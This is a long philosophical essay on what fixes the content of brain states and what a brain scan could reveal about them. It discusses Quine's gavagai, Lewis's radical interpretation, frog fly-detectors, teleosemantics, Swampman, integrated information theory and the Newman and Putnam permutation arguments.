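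Fodor's best argument starts from the fact that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that Ana phoned Ben, for example, can also think that Ben phoned Ana. This would be a coincidence if each thought were a single state without parts, but we should expect it if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different arrangements. The same explanation covers how we can think thoughts that nobody has had before, since a finite stock of symbols can combine in unlimited ways.

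Thoughts would be much easier to read if the brain's code built them from reusable parts. Ten names and ten verbs make a thousand thoughts of the form "X phoned Y", if X and Y can be the same person. A scientist who knew the twenty symbols and the rule for ordering them could read all thousand. If the code had no parts, she would have to learn the symbol for each thought separately.

Dennett was not convinced that the brain must use a code that an outsider could learn in this way. He describes a row of nine light bulbs, which has 512 patterns of lit and unlit bulbs and so can transmit the numbers 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, an observer who has learned the number for each bulb when it alone is lit can work out the rest by adding. But the patterns would carry just as much information if someone had assigned the numbers at random. An observer who had learned 500 of those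 random pairs would still have 12 patterns and 12 numbers left, which she could match in 479,001,600 ways. Dennett thought that the brain obviously uses arbitrary codes like this for some limited purposes, and he left open whether it could use them for everything.

Fodor's argument makes that unlikely for thoughts such as those about Ana and Ben. It does not show that these thoughts are sentences, because other kinds of representation also have parts that can be rearranged. A map, for example, can show the church north of the mill or the mill north of the church. The argument also does not undermine Dennett's point about storage, and Fodor agreed that a thinking machine must follow some rules that it does not represent. A scientist who had found the inner sentences and worked out their grammar would still need to know which symbol stood for Ana.

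### Quine's rabbits

Learning which symbol stands for what is hard even when the speaker can answer questions. In *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960), a linguist meets a people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit". Once she thinks she knows how these people say yes and no, she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations. They agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree otherwise.

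This supports her translation of the whole utterance, but it does not show what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever she points to a rabbit, she also points to a part of one and a stage of one. She could try asking whether the gavagai she saw this morning is the same gavagai as the one in front of her, but for that she needs a word for "the same". Suppose she has settled on "plim". One translation manual gives "gavagai" as "rabbit" and "plim" as "is the same as". A rival manual gives "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" and "plim" as "is a stage of the same animal as". On either manual, the speaker says yes if a single rabbit appears twice and no if two rabbits appear.

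The linguist may find evidence against the rival manuals. If "gavagai" means an attached part of a rabbit, speakers should agree that a brown rabbit with a white foot has a white gavagai, but they may deny it. The philosopher Gareth Evans raised cases of this kind in 1975. A defender of the manual can translate the word for "white" as "part of a white animal" when it goes with "gavagai", but each such repair makes the manual more complicated. Whether the rival manuals can be ruled out therefore depends partly on whether simplicity is evidence of what people mean or only a convenience for the translator.

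In Dolan's (1967) summary, Quine concluded more generally that the evidence limits the possible translation manuals but always leaves some that conflict. He thought that no fact decides between them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, a brain scanner would not help, because every physical fact is compatible with more than one manual. For example, a cell that fires whenever a speaker sees a rabbit also fires whenever he sees a rabbit stage.

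The rabbit example supports only part of this. The two manuals agree on when each sentence is true but differ on the parts of sentences, so agreement on whole sentences leaves the reference of words open. Permutation arguments extend this result to every word in a language. The rabbit example does not illustrate Quine's further claim that equally good manuals could differ on whole sentences, so that one translated a remark as something true and another as something false.

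### Davidson's principle of charity

Quine's linguist assumed that people say "Gavagai" because they have noticed a rabbit. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made such assumptions explicit. Suppose Marta says the same unfamiliar sentence every time it rains. It may mean "It is raining", and she has noticed the rain. Or it may mean "It is snowing", and she always mistakes rain for snow. What she says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so an interpreter who knows neither has one observation and two unknowns. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter has to work out both together, since no one can know Marta's beliefs in detail before understanding what she says.

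Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter should look for a theory on which the speaker is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. This rules out the theory that Marta is always wrong about the weather, because the interpreter has to assume that she notices much the same things as the interpreter does and draws reasonable conclusions from them. Charity can't settle whether a speaker is talking about a rabbit or a rabbit stage, because he is equally right either way.

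Charity gives bad results if it is applied too simply. If Karl grew up in a house where the only thermometer read ten degrees too high, the interpreter should expect him to be wrong about the temperature. Lewis therefore revised the principle to say that Karl should have roughly the beliefs we would have reached from his evidence, and roughly our basic values. He allowed for some differences due to upbringing. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

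### Lewis's constraints on Karl

Lewis's interpreter, who knows every physical fact about Karl, must find three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis proposed six constraints that a correct interpretation should satisfy. He took them from common sense rather than science because he thought they help define what belief, desire and meaning are.

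| Constraint | What the interpreter should do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Give Karl the beliefs and values we might have had with his life history | Karl learns from evidence roughly as we do and shares our basic values |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that make his actions good choices | He generally acts for reasons |
| Truthfulness | Interpret his sentences so that he tries to say them only when they are true, and expects the same of others | He belongs to a community whose members generally tell each other the truth |
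| Generativity | Find a finite and fairly simple set of rules for what his sentences mean | His language has a systematic grammar |
| Manifestation | Take what he is disposed to say as what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret | He normally says what he thinks |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires in his language as in ours | Sentences in the two languages can express the same thoughts |

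An interpreter has to combine several constraints. Suppose Karl minds getting wet as much as losing 10 euros and thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. He should then accept up to 6 euros' worth of trouble to carry an umbrella. He should accept the same amount if he thinks the probability is 0.3 but minds getting wet twice as much, so an interpreter who sees only how much trouble he would take cannot separate the belief from the desire. Charity helps, because Karl has looked at the same sky as everyone else and so probably thinks rain is about as likely as they do. Watching him bet on the weather would also help, if winning the money matters to him equally in rain and sunshine.

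Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from what Karl does and the evidence he has had, and then the meanings of his words. The interpreter never has to find sentences in Karl's brain, so this method could succeed even if Dennett is right about brain writing. The brain still matters, because its structure determines what Karl would do in situations that never arise.

That is more evidence than Dennett allowed in the case of Sam. Lewis's interpreter would know how Sam would have judged the same canvas if he had thought a stranger painted it, and which paintings he would save from a fire if nobody could ever find out. Leaving his son's paintings to burn would suggest that he knows they are bad. These facts might not settle the matter, since a man blinded by love might see the faults as soon as he thought someone else was the painter. But although Sam's actual behaviour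 fits both stories, the physical facts as a whole might fit only one.

### How much remains undetermined

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He agreed with Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their parts mean, so Quine's rabbit example remains a problem. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and different compromises may then be equally good. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

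Lewis would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants, or about when his sentences are true. He wrote that if anyone proved the known constraints allowed this, it would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". The remark states this conviction without arguing for it. It makes the view hard to refute, because Lewis could answer any counterexample by saying a constraint is missing. Someone who sides with Quine can reply that a further constraint would reflect our preference for one interpretation rather than a fact about Karl.

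In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later decided that studying Karl alone was a mistake. He compared Karl to a defective Texas Instruments 58C calculator. In a normal 58C, a certain physical state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In the defective one, that state no longer does its usual job, so someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis said the machine is still storing the number, because the state has that role in calculators of its kind. Similarly, what Karl's brain states mean may depend partly on what they do in other people. This assumes a group of people whose brains are alike in the relevant ways, and Lewis admitted that human brains might differ too much for that. He added that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes disagree.

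Lewis also limited what the interpreter should look for. In his example, Pierre has heard of a city called Londres and believes that it is pretty. Londres is London, so he believes that London is pretty. But if he had heard the name used for Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, even if everything in his head were the same. Lewis wanted the interpretation to include only the belief common to both cases, which guides Pierre's behaviour. Someone who examined only Pierre's head could therefore find out that he admires a city he knows as Londres, but not which city it is. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates the same limit with water.

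## What gives a brain state its content, and where a reader would have to look

Lewis's interpreter had to make sense of a whole person at once. Other philosophers have started with a single signal in an animal's nervous system, usually a frog's, and asked what makes it about one thing rather than another. If they could answer that, a reader would know which facts to collect.

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. The researchers put an aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface. One group of fibres responded when a small dark object moved into view, but not when the general lighting changed. A fibre that covered about 7 degrees of the visual field did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees wide that entered edge first,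 but responded well when the square entered corner first. Waving a large colour photograph of grass and flowers at the eye produced no response. The fibre fired strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. In a passage reproduced in *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, they say they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

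A frog will starve among motionless food, but it will leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect. Suppose it snaps at a pellet. If the signal from these fibres means that there is a fly, the frog has made a mistake, but if it means that there is something small, dark and moving, the frog was right and just unlucky that the thing wasn't food. Recordings of the fibres can't show which meaning is correct, because they would be the same either way.

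### Causes and information

The simplest proposal is that a signal is about whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so it would mean "fly or pellet". Anything else that triggered the signal would also become part of its meaning, so the frog could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a related difficulty. A fly affects the fibre only through light and a pattern on the retina, which are also causes of the signal, so the theory must explain why the signal is about the fly instead.

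Fred Dretske began with indication, a stricter relation than causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a signal indicates something only if the probability of that thing, given the signal, is 1 under the relevant background conditions. Suppose that the fibre fires for every small, dark, moving thing in a pond and for nothing else, and that 95 of every 100 such things are insects. The signal then indicates something small, dark and moving, but not an insect, because the probability of an insect given the signal is only 0.95.

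Like Grice's natural meaning, indication cannot be false, so Dretske proposed that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. A signal acquires this function when evolution or learning gives it control of some movement because of what it indicates. The signal can misrepresent because it keeps this function even when it fails to perform it, just as a stuck fuel gauge still has the function of showing how much fuel is left.

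Dretske saw that this can leave a signal's content ambiguous, and he used ocean bacteria as an example. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them upwards to their death. The magnets' signal is then wrong if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In the same way, the frog's signal could represent either the fly or the pattern on the frog's retina.

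Dretske first replied that an animal has determinate contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If a frog could keep learning to recognise flies in new ways, such as by their buzz or smell, no fixed list of sounds, smells and retinal patterns would cover all the causes of its signal, and flies would be all that those causes had in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is finite. The reply also seems to rule out determinate content in any detector an animal is born with. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all.

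Fodor tried to explain content without functions. He held that a signal means flies if flies cause it, other things cause it only because flies do, and flies don't depend on those things in the same way. This works for a person who mistakes a fox for a dog, since foxes would not make her think of dogs if dogs didn't. It works badly for a frog's fly detector. If flies became large and pale, they would no longer set off the signal but pellets still would, so the pellets' effect doesn't depend on the flies'. Flies set off the signal only because they are small, dark and moving, and anything small, dark and moving does so only through the pattern it casts on the retina, so by Fodor's test the signal seems to mean the retinal pattern. But an electrode can make the fibre fire without depending on any of these causes, so none of them meets his condition.

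A reader who accepted a causal theory would need to know what triggers the signal and how reliably. She could learn a lot from the frog's body alone, since the wiring of the eye determines which patterns of light make the fibre fire. But she would have to look at the pond to find out whether those patterns usually come from flies.

### The history of the detector

Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal. She calls the system that flicks out the tongue the signal's consumer. This system spread among frogs because it fed them, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. She concludes that the signal means frog food. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it led to food often enough to help the frogs that used it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkey alarm calls, where the hearers' behaviour determines what a call means.

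Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, so it can't have evolved to respond to them. It evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, and she takes those to be the content. She excludes patterns on the retina because the system responds to the things by responding to the patterns, not the other way round. On her view, the frog isn't wrong about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

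Fodor argued that natural selection could never settle whether a frog's brain state represents flies or small dark moving things. If all the flies in a pond are small dark moving things, and all the small dark moving things are flies, then a frog that snaps at one snaps at the other and gets the same benefit. The usual answer is that two things can always occur together even though only one helps an animal survive. Hearts make a thumping noise whenever they pump, but they evolved because they pump. This answer works for hearts, but it doesn't decide between food and small dark moving things, because both helped frogs survive. Frogs got food by detecting small dark moving things.

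Millikan and Neander can agree on every fact about the history of frogs and still disagree about what the frog's signal means. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an imaginary species, makes it harder to avoid choosing between their theories. A mutation gives these colour-blind animals a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, even though a kimu may never have met a snorf and would happily walk up to a group of them that had a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state means red, which seems closer to what the kimu notice and to how vision scientists would describe them.

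David Papineau, who has a similar theory, thinks that what a frog's signal means may be indeterminate, and that this isn't a problem. That's easier to accept about a frog's signal than about a doctor's thought, when a patient wants to know whether it is about measles. It is also unclear how a history of survival could explain thoughts about quarks or democracy. Defenders of these theories appeal to learning and to combinations of simpler concepts, but they haven't worked out the details.

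Davidson raised a different difficulty in 1987. He imagined that particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. The duplicate goes to Davidson's house and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. If the same accident produced a frog, its fibres would fire when a fly passed, and its tongue would shoot out and catch the fly. But neither the tongue nor the fibres evolved, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories they have no functions, and the signal isn't about anything. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* describes the general view behind this result, that representation is a scientific kind and things belong to it because of their history of selection.

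Many people can believe this of the frog but not of Swampman, who seems to think just as Davidson did. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembled a duplicate of his old Tercel, and that the needle on its dashboard didn't move with the level in the tank. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though people would say it was broken. Millikan and Neander add that intuitions don't tell us what a thing really is, so Swampman may only seem to have thoughts. People once didn't know that water was H2O, and would have called a different liquid water if it looked and tasted the same.

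The replies are more convincing for functions than for experience. If Swampman has the same sensation of red that Davidson had, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a content. Dretske denies that Swampman would have the sensation. Someone who finds this denial incredible has a reason to look for content in the brain's present state, even if she accepts everything Dretske said about the car.

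### Maps in the head

A map of the London Underground represents the order of the stations on each line because its marks are in the same order. Facchin defines structural representations as things that represent their targets through this kind of structural similarity. The similarity can be quite abstract, as in Leibniz's account of expression.

Robert Cummins and, separately, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie developed theories of mental content along these lines. O'Brien and Opie hold that brain states represent things when the physical relations among the states match relations among the things. Cummins distinguishes what a representation depicts from its target, the thing someone applies it to on a particular occasion. If a tourist uses a map of Leeds to get around York, the map still depicts the layout of Leeds, and her mistake is to apply it to York. The distinction explains how errors are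 possible without making content depend on what usually causes a representation.

A single firing fibre has no parts arranged like a fly. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that structural representations differ in kind from detectors, and that they are clear cases of representation because a system exploits the match between their structure and what they represent. By that standard, one of the frog's fibres is only a detector. But each of the frog's optic nerves has about half a million fibres, and their endings in the brain form a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring endings correspond to neighbouring directions. This map could be a structural representation of where things are.

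But matching structures are everywhere. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already match the towns, mountains and rivers of India under some pairing of pebbles with places. Nobody could have used the pebbles to find the way to Delhi, so the British still had to survey India. The next section covers mathematical results that show how little a match establishes by itself.

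Shea therefore counts a match only if the system uses it. Some later process must respond systematically to the relation among the brain states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to what the system does. The match must also help explain how the system reliably achieves something that evolution, learning or its own survival has reinforced. His example is the rat hippocampus, which has cells that fire at particular places. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and rats use this pattern to find short routes to food. So when two of these cells are active together, this represents that their places are close.

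Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Someone could order the calls by how high off the ground each predator is usually found. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two, so the calls don't represent height. In the frog, the order of the nerve endings represents the order of directions only if the circuits that aim the tongue respond to that order. Shea mentions a similar debate about the layout of the primary visual cortex in other animals.

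Shea also says that a reader should look for what the animal reliably achieves, think of ways it could be doing so by keeping track of its surroundings, and then record from the brain, or interfere with it, to find out which of these it uses. Interference can overturn a promising reading. Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced an area of the parietal cortex whose signal many researchers had thought important for decisions, and behaviour did not change. Besides the brain, the reader needs to know the animal's behaviour, its habitat and some of its past. She needs less of its past than Millikan's theory requires, because it is enough that what the animal achieves has helped it survive. The brain states of the frog from the swamp would presumably begin to have content once it had lived for a while on the flies it caught.

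### Content as a scientist's description

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan suggests a way to stop arguing about whether the signal means fly or food. In her view, there is no special relation between a brain state and what it represents. Scientists explain what an animal does by describing physical processes, the mathematical functions these compute, and the correlations between inner states and the animal's normal surroundings. When they add that a state represents something, they are giving what she calls a gloss, an informal description of this explanation.

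The choice of gloss depends on what the scientist is trying to explain. She may say that the frog's signal means "fly" if she is studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" if she wants to know how the signal helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" if she wants to know how the mechanism works. These glosses don't compete. One of Egan's reasons for this view, given in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, is that none of the naturalistic theories on offer picks out contents as precise as the ones we assume mental representations have, and the frog example supports her.

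A gloss is useful because it lets scientists sort what the mechanism does into successes and mistakes. Wolfgang, a reader of Egan's article, objected that scientists who talk of a "prey-catching mechanism" have already interpreted the frog, so they cannot first describe the bare mechanism and then add the gloss. Egan answered that scientists may use content to describe what they want to explain without using it in the explanation. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues, against Egan, that content does help explain things in some parts of neuroscience. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies see a tension in Egan's view, which treats the physical carriers of content as real but makes the content depend on our purposes.

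If Egan is right, a reader can still discover what makes the fibre fire and what the frog does next, but not which of three useful descriptions is true.

Alex Rosenberg goes further and denies that brain states have content. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), he argues that one clump of matter cannot be about another. He says physics gives a complete account of the neurons that are supposed to be about Paris, and that account includes nothing that makes them about Paris. He thinks natural selection is the only natural process that could have produced content, but that it cannot produce anything as precise as a proposition. On his view, a frog has a circuit that lets it catch flies, but the circuit has no content about flies.

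Critics object that Rosenberg's own book would then be meaningless, since its sentences would express no thoughts. He answers that the book can still rearrange the circuits in a reader's brain so that she deals with the world more successfully. This answer avoids an outright contradiction, but it leaves him without an obvious way to say that his theory is true and his opponents' theories are false. A more modest position is that the frog's signal has no precise content but human thoughts do.

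### Two brains alike and two contents

On several of these theories, two brains that are exactly alike can have states with different contents. The best-known argument for this is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. In 1975 he imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O but a different compound, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could tell the difference, a man named Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth both think "Water is wet". Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his duplicate's refers to XYZ. Others extended this conclusion from words to thoughts. If they are right, a reader could not tell from a perfect scan of either brain which liquid its owner is thinking about.

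Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two men can't be duplicates down to the last molecule, but the argument works just as well with a substance that isn't found in the body. For example, people once used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which they couldn't tell apart. Someone who had only encountered jadeite might have had a duplicate who had only encountered nephrite.

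Frogs illustrate the same point if we change the use of the signal rather than the chemistry. Suppose a second species has the same kind of brain but lives on algae. It flicks its tongue at small dark moving things because this protected its ancestors from parasites. On Millikan's theory, the signal means food in the first species and parasites in the second. On Neander's theory, it means something small, dark and moving in both. So even people who think content depends on history would disagree about whether scans of the two species support the same reading.

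Internalists reply that Oscar and his duplicate also have something in common, which they call narrow content. Both men believe that the clear liquid around them is wet, drink it when thirsty, and would be equally surprised to learn its chemical formula. Internalists say that this shared content is what explains the men's behaviour, as Lewis said of Pierre's belief about the city he knew as Londres. Fodor also argued that science should classify things by what they can cause, and duplicate brains can cause exactly the same things. But biologists don't always classify this way, since they still count a failed kidney as a kidney even though it can no longer filter blood adequately.

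Narrow content is also hard to state exactly. "The clear liquid around here" picks out different liquids on the two planets, so a sentence containing it has no single truth condition until we add where the speaker is. Some internalists accept this and treat narrow content as a rule that gives H2O for a thinker on Earth and XYZ for a thinker on Twin Earth.

Even if the internalists are right, a reader with a perfect scan would still need to know how physical states fix narrow contents.

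### Content from experience

Some philosophers think that content comes from consciousness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that what it is like to have an experience is enough to make it about something. Someone looking at a red apple seems to see a round red thing in front of her, and she would even if she were a brain in a vat that had never encountered an apple. On their view, which apple her experience is about may depend on the outside world, but its basic content doesn't.

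Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have developed this idea in different ways. Kriegel allows unconscious states to have content in a secondary sense, if an ideal interpreter would assign it to them. Mendelovici identifies the basic kind of content with experience. One of her arguments concerns reliable mistakes. Perhaps nothing is red in quite the way that tomatoes look red, in which case we misrepresent tomatoes every time we see one. Such a consistent error is hard to explain if the content of a perception is whatever it reliably detects, but it makes sense if the content is how things look.

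The frog's signal then has content of the basic kind only if the frog has experiences. If it does, the signal may contribute to an experience of something darting past, whatever the frog evolved to catch. A reader would need to find out what it is like to be the frog. She could not learn that from a recording of the optic nerve alone, because she would also need to know which brain states go with which experiences.

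Many thoughts seem to have much more content than feeling. Two people may have almost the same experience when one thinks about inflation and the other about interest rates, and a person who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Horgan and Tienson answer that thinking has its own distinctive feel, while Mendelovici says that much of what we call the content of thoughts comes from how we interpret ourselves. The theory is most convincing for perception, which plainly involves experience, and least convincing for the kind of unspoken belief that Dennett attributed to Sam.

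### Computing meaning from causal structure

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced, offers a procedure for deriving the content of an experience from the physical system that has it. On this theory, an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within the system. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, applied the procedure to the experience of space, which they thought easier to examine by introspection than colour or pain. When someone looks at an empty canvas, she experiences countless spots, large and small. They overlap and join to make larger spots, and some contain others. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* adds that every spot overlaps itself. According to the theory, a grid of connected units has causes and effects that overlap and contain one another in the same way.

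The connections matter even if they make no difference to what the system does. *Of maps and grids* compares a grid network, in which neighbouring units affect each other, with a map network that lacks those connections. Both can turn an eye towards a bright dot, and standard neuroscience can explain how, but according to integrated information theory only the grid has the structure needed to experience the dot as being somewhere in space.

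Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, apply the theory to meaning. They call the meaning of an experience intrinsic because it doesn't depend on anything outside the system, so that a dream of a forest can mean the same as the sight of one. They assume that the system consists of units with two states, on and off, and that time passes in steps. To find the meaning of its present state, one would proceed as follows:

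1. Put the system into each of its possible states and record the probability of every state that could come next. Watching it is not enough, because some states might never occur naturally.
2. Find the group of units that forms the most unified whole. To do this, take each candidate group, measure how specifically it determines its own past and future states, and see how much of this is lost when you divide the group at its weakest point. The group that loses the most is the conscious one, which the theory calls a complex.
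3. Take every subset of units within the complex and find the cause and effect that its present state specifies most irreducibly. Each subset that passes the test contributes what the theory calls a distinction.
4. Find where the causes and effects of different distinctions overlap. These overlaps are relations.
5. The distinctions and relations together are the cause-effect structure. According to the theory, this structure is both how the experience feels and what it means to the subject.

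The environment enters the account only afterwards, as a trigger. Mayner and colleagues measure how strongly a stimulus triggered the state of a given set of units. Let *p* be the probability of that state after the stimulus, and *q* its average probability over all possible stimuli, weighted equally. If *p* is greater than *q*, the triggering coefficient is log₂(*p*/*q*) divided by log₂(1/*q*). Suppose a dark dot on the frog's left puts some units into a certain state half the time, and the average probability of that state over all stimuli is one eighth. The coefficient is 2 bits divided by 3 bits, or about 0.67. It would be 1 if the dot always produced that state.

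The state's meaning comes from the connections within the complex, not from the dot. The theory therefore doesn't directly settle whether the frog's signal means fly or food. The optic nerve fibres may not belong to the complex, in which case they only trigger meanings elsewhere. Mayner and colleagues expect that in a well-adapted animal, evolution and learning will have shaped the connections so that intrinsic meanings fit the environment. They call this fit "matching" and illustrated their measures with small simulated systems.

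Nobody could carry out the procedure on a brain. Ten units have 1,024 possible states and 1,023 subsets to examine, and 300 units have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a practical limit, so a defender can still say that the meaning is there whether or not anyone can compute it.

Other criticisms concern integrated information theory itself. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates could have any amount of integrated information. According to the theory, it could therefore be more conscious than a person, although it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues pointed out that for any network with feedback, one can build another without feedback that responds to every input in the same way over any given period. According to the theory, the first is conscious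 and the second is not, but no behaviour, including the systems' reports about themselves, could confirm this. Defenders answer that we can test the theory on human brains first and then extend it to other systems.

The theory also offers a reader less than it seems to. Haun and Tononi already knew what space feels like, and they used that experience to look for a causal structure that matched it. A scientist who computed the structure of a frog's experience might recognise something like space in it. But if she found a structure unlike any in her own brain, she could describe it completely and still not know what it was like for the frog. She would also need to know about the frog's surroundings before she could say that it had mistaken a pellet for a fly, because an intrinsic meaning isn't true or false of anything outside the system.

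### What a brain scan could reveal

For the comparison below, suppose a scan provides every physical fact about a brain at one moment, including how each part would respond to interference, but nothing about the brain's past or surroundings.

| Theory | What fixes content | Could a scan of the brain alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information with a function (Dretske) | What the state has the function of indicating | No. The reader needs to know how the state came to control behaviour and what it indicated at the time |
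| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | The cause on which the state's other causes depend | No. The reader needs the laws that connect the brain with things outside it |
| Use of the signal (Millikan) | The condition that had to hold for past uses of the signal to help | No. The reader needs the history of the system that uses the signal |
| Production of the signal (Neander) | What the sensory system evolved to respond to | No, though the scan would show what the system can respond to |
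| Structural resemblance (Cummins; O'Brien and Opie) | A match between relations among brain states and relations among things | Only in part. The scan gives the structure in the brain, which may match many things |
| Correlation or structure in use (Shea) | The correlation or match that explains how the animal succeeds | No. The reader also needs the animal's behaviour, habitat and some of its past |
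| Content as a gloss (Egan) | What the scientist is trying to explain | No. The brain does not determine a single correct description |
| No content (Rosenberg) | Nothing | There is no content to reveal |
| Narrow content | The thinker's internal physical state | Yes in principle, if the reader knows how physical states fix narrow contents |
| Phenomenal intentionality (Horgan and Tienson; Kriegel; Mendelovici) | What experience is like, at least for the basic kind of content | Only if the reader knows which brain states go with which experiences |
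| Integrated information theory (Mayner and colleagues) | The system's own cause-effect structure | Yes in principle, if the theory is true, though the computation is far out of reach |

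## When relations among signs are enough to fix the code: mathematical results

Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out how much a reader can learn by matching structures. If any match counts, she learns almost nothing about the code. Under the right restrictions, she can sometimes find the whole code without any examples of signs paired with their meanings, and she can calculate roughly how many signs she will need.

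### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our experience. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. He explained that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that related members go with related members. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

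Suppose we know that some relation among a spoon, a candle, a key and an onion has the structure of a ring, in which each object is related to two others. We learn only that there are four objects, because we could write their names around a circle in any order and define a relation that holds between neighbours. We could define a relation with any other structure that four things can have in the same way, and this works for any number of things. So if we know only that some relation gives the outside world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

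Newman argued that excluding relations we make up by listing pairs would not solve Russell's problem, because real relations are also easy to find. If we name one of the four objects with a Greek letter and the other three with Roman letters, then "has a name from a different alphabet" relates the first object to each of the others. This relation is trivial, but it is more than a list of pairs. Russell would have to exclude trivial relations and keep important ones, but he could not compare the importance of relations when he knew only which things they relate. Newman concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as which events are causally close to each other.

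Readers have usually taken Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as a concession. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the word "not" is missing from the text, and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to all causal theories of perception.

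The objection also applies to reading brains. If a scientist reports that some relation or other arranges a person's brain states in a ring, like the hues on a colour wheel, she has told us only that there are enough states to form one. But if she first chooses a physical relation, such as how many active cells two states share, and then finds that it arranges the states in a ring, she has made a discovery, because the result could have been different.

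### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam found a similar freedom in language. Suppose Ana phoned Ben, and there were no other calls among Ana, Ben and Cleo. On a perverse interpretation, "Ana" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Cleo, "Cleo" refers to Ana, and "phoned" refers to a relation that holds only from Ben to Cleo. "Ana phoned Ben" is still true, and "Ben phoned Cleo" is still false. Every other sentence made from these words also keeps its truth value, because the change in the verb cancels out the change in the names.

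In 1981 Putnam showed that the trick can also preserve whether a sentence is true in every possible situation, not only the actual one. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" as follows. In any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual meanings. In every other situation, they refer to things that are never on one another, such as cherries and quarks. The reinterpreted sentence is still true in exactly the situations where a cat is on a mat. Quine's problem about rabbits therefore affects every word in a language, even for someone who knows when each sentence would be true.

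PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. He used the argument against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that even an ideal theory could be false. Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) points out that Newman had anticipated the argument, apart from some mathematical detail.

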